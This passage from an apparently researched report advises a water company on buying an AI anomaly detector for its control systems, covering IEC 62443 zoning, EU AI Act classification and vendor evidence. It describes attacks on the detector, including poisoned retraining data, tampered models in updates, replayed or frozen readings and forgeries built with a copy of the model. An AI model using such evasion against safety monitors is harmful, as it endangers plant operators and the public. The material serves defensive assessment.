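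Zoning works best for the vendor link. If the company never opens a conduit from the vendor into the plant, an intruder at the vendor can't use one. The protection weakens when the company needs the link and permits it. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025) applies the series to internet-connected industrial devices and acknowledges that they bring new communication channels. Zoning also can't detect a tampered model in an update. In the same Food Engineering article, Sean Tufts of Claroty recommends validating third-party models before installing them.

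The argument is weaker for falsified readings. PLC 1 has to report to the SCADA server, so the company permits that traffic, and a forged level travels through the same conduit as a true one. Good zoning makes it harder for an intruder to reach the link. The series also contains requirements for communication integrity, which Reynolds doesn't mention. These would help more, if the plant's old controllers can meet them.

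Poisoned data can likewise pass from the PLCs to the historian and on to the vendor along permitted paths. The organisational side of the series is more useful here. *Guidance on security protection* (2025) reports that ISA has published a technical report on day-to-day security that combines technical controls with process maturity and clear accountability. The company could apply this by requiring one named engineer to approve every recording before retraining.

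Zones keep an outsider from causing a flood of false alarms, but they don't stop an intruder on a machine that is allowed to send readings. Following IEC 62443 would thus remove much of the danger from the vendor link and make the other attacks harder to start. Reynolds was discussing where the data go when AI comes built into control systems, and his advice on that is sound, but it doesn't show that a learned detector will raise an alarm when it should.

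### The detector under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the supply of water. Article 15 requires providers to design these systems for an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions measures against data poisoning and against inputs designed to make a model err.

The company's detector may not qualify as a safety component. Recital 55 (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*) says that components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify, but it lists systems for monitoring water pressure as an example of safety components. A process-level detector resembles both because it looks for intruders by checking the water.

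The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, which accompany draft guidelines, resolve only the easier cases. An AI system that monitors a power grid's network traffic and alerts security staff is not high-risk, so a network-level detector that only raises alarms probably isn't either. An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water system is high-risk. Anomaly detection in a grid's operating data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdown, but not if a human operator checks the anomalies to inform a decision. An alarm that prompts an operator to close the inlet valve could fit either description.

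The classification also depends on what the detector does. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, lists six safety functions that bring a system into scope, including detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm and controlling or limiting such harm. A detector that closes the inlet valve itself would be much harder to exclude from scope than one that sends an alarm, especially if the vendor also advertises it as protection against overflows caused by faulty equipment.

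The exemption makes sense when the detector is an extra alarm, because the older safeguards remain in place if it is fooled. It makes less sense when a company replaces those safeguards with the detector. The vendor could sell the same product for "cybersecurity" in both cases, and Article 15 might not apply in either.

Other parts of the Act could still cover the product. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that, in a document about wireless equipment, the Commission took a stricter view of AI-based cybersecurity components. So a detector inside a wireless gateway might fall under different rules from one on a server.

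Vendors also have more time than the original Act gave them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the high-risk duties had moved to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Until the duties apply, a water company that wants proof of robustness has to require it by contract.

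### What to ask of the vendor

The company should set its targets before it sees the product. A fictional assessment of AI for generator maintenance in CISA's guidance does this, setting targets such as 25% less downtime and requiring that false alarms be rare. For the water plant, the targets might be at most one false alarm a week and an alarm within five minutes of a valve being forced open.

A short demonstration can't show that a detector meets such targets. A detector that misses 18% of attacks still has about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 15 attacks in a test, since $0.82^{15} \approx 0.05$. A month without false alarms is similarly weak evidence. If false alarms occur at random at an average of three a month, about one month in twenty will have none.

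The company should ask for the following evidence:

- **Detection by attack.** The vendor should list each test attack, whether the detector caught it and how long it took, alongside the results of simple written rules on the same data. An F1 score alone isn't enough.
- **False alarms on the plant's own data.** The test should cover at least three months, including maintenance days and restarts, and count the alarms that engineers would receive.
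- **Concealment.** The vendor should report results for replayed readings, frozen readings and forgeries made with a copy of the model. An independent tester should deliver them over a test network, because edited recordings can overstate the danger.
- **Retraining.** The company needs the origin of the training data, the name of the person who approves each new version, the results on the stored attacks before and after the change, and a way to return to the previous version.
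- **Connections.** A complete list should cover every connection that the product opens or accepts. The company can check it against a recording of the product's traffic during a trial without internet access.
- **Explanations.** PETRAS recommends tools that show where, when and why the data looked abnormal. The vendor should let the plant's own operators try them on attacks they haven't seen before.
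- **Certificates.** If the vendor cites IEC 62443, the company should ask which part. A certificate for secure development or for a product's security functions doesn't measure how many attacks the model detects.

CISA recommends testing first on dedicated infrastructure, then on realistic equipment outside production, and finally in the working plant. The company could make the final payment depend on that last stage, in which the new detector would run alongside the old one for three months without being able to control the valves or pumps.
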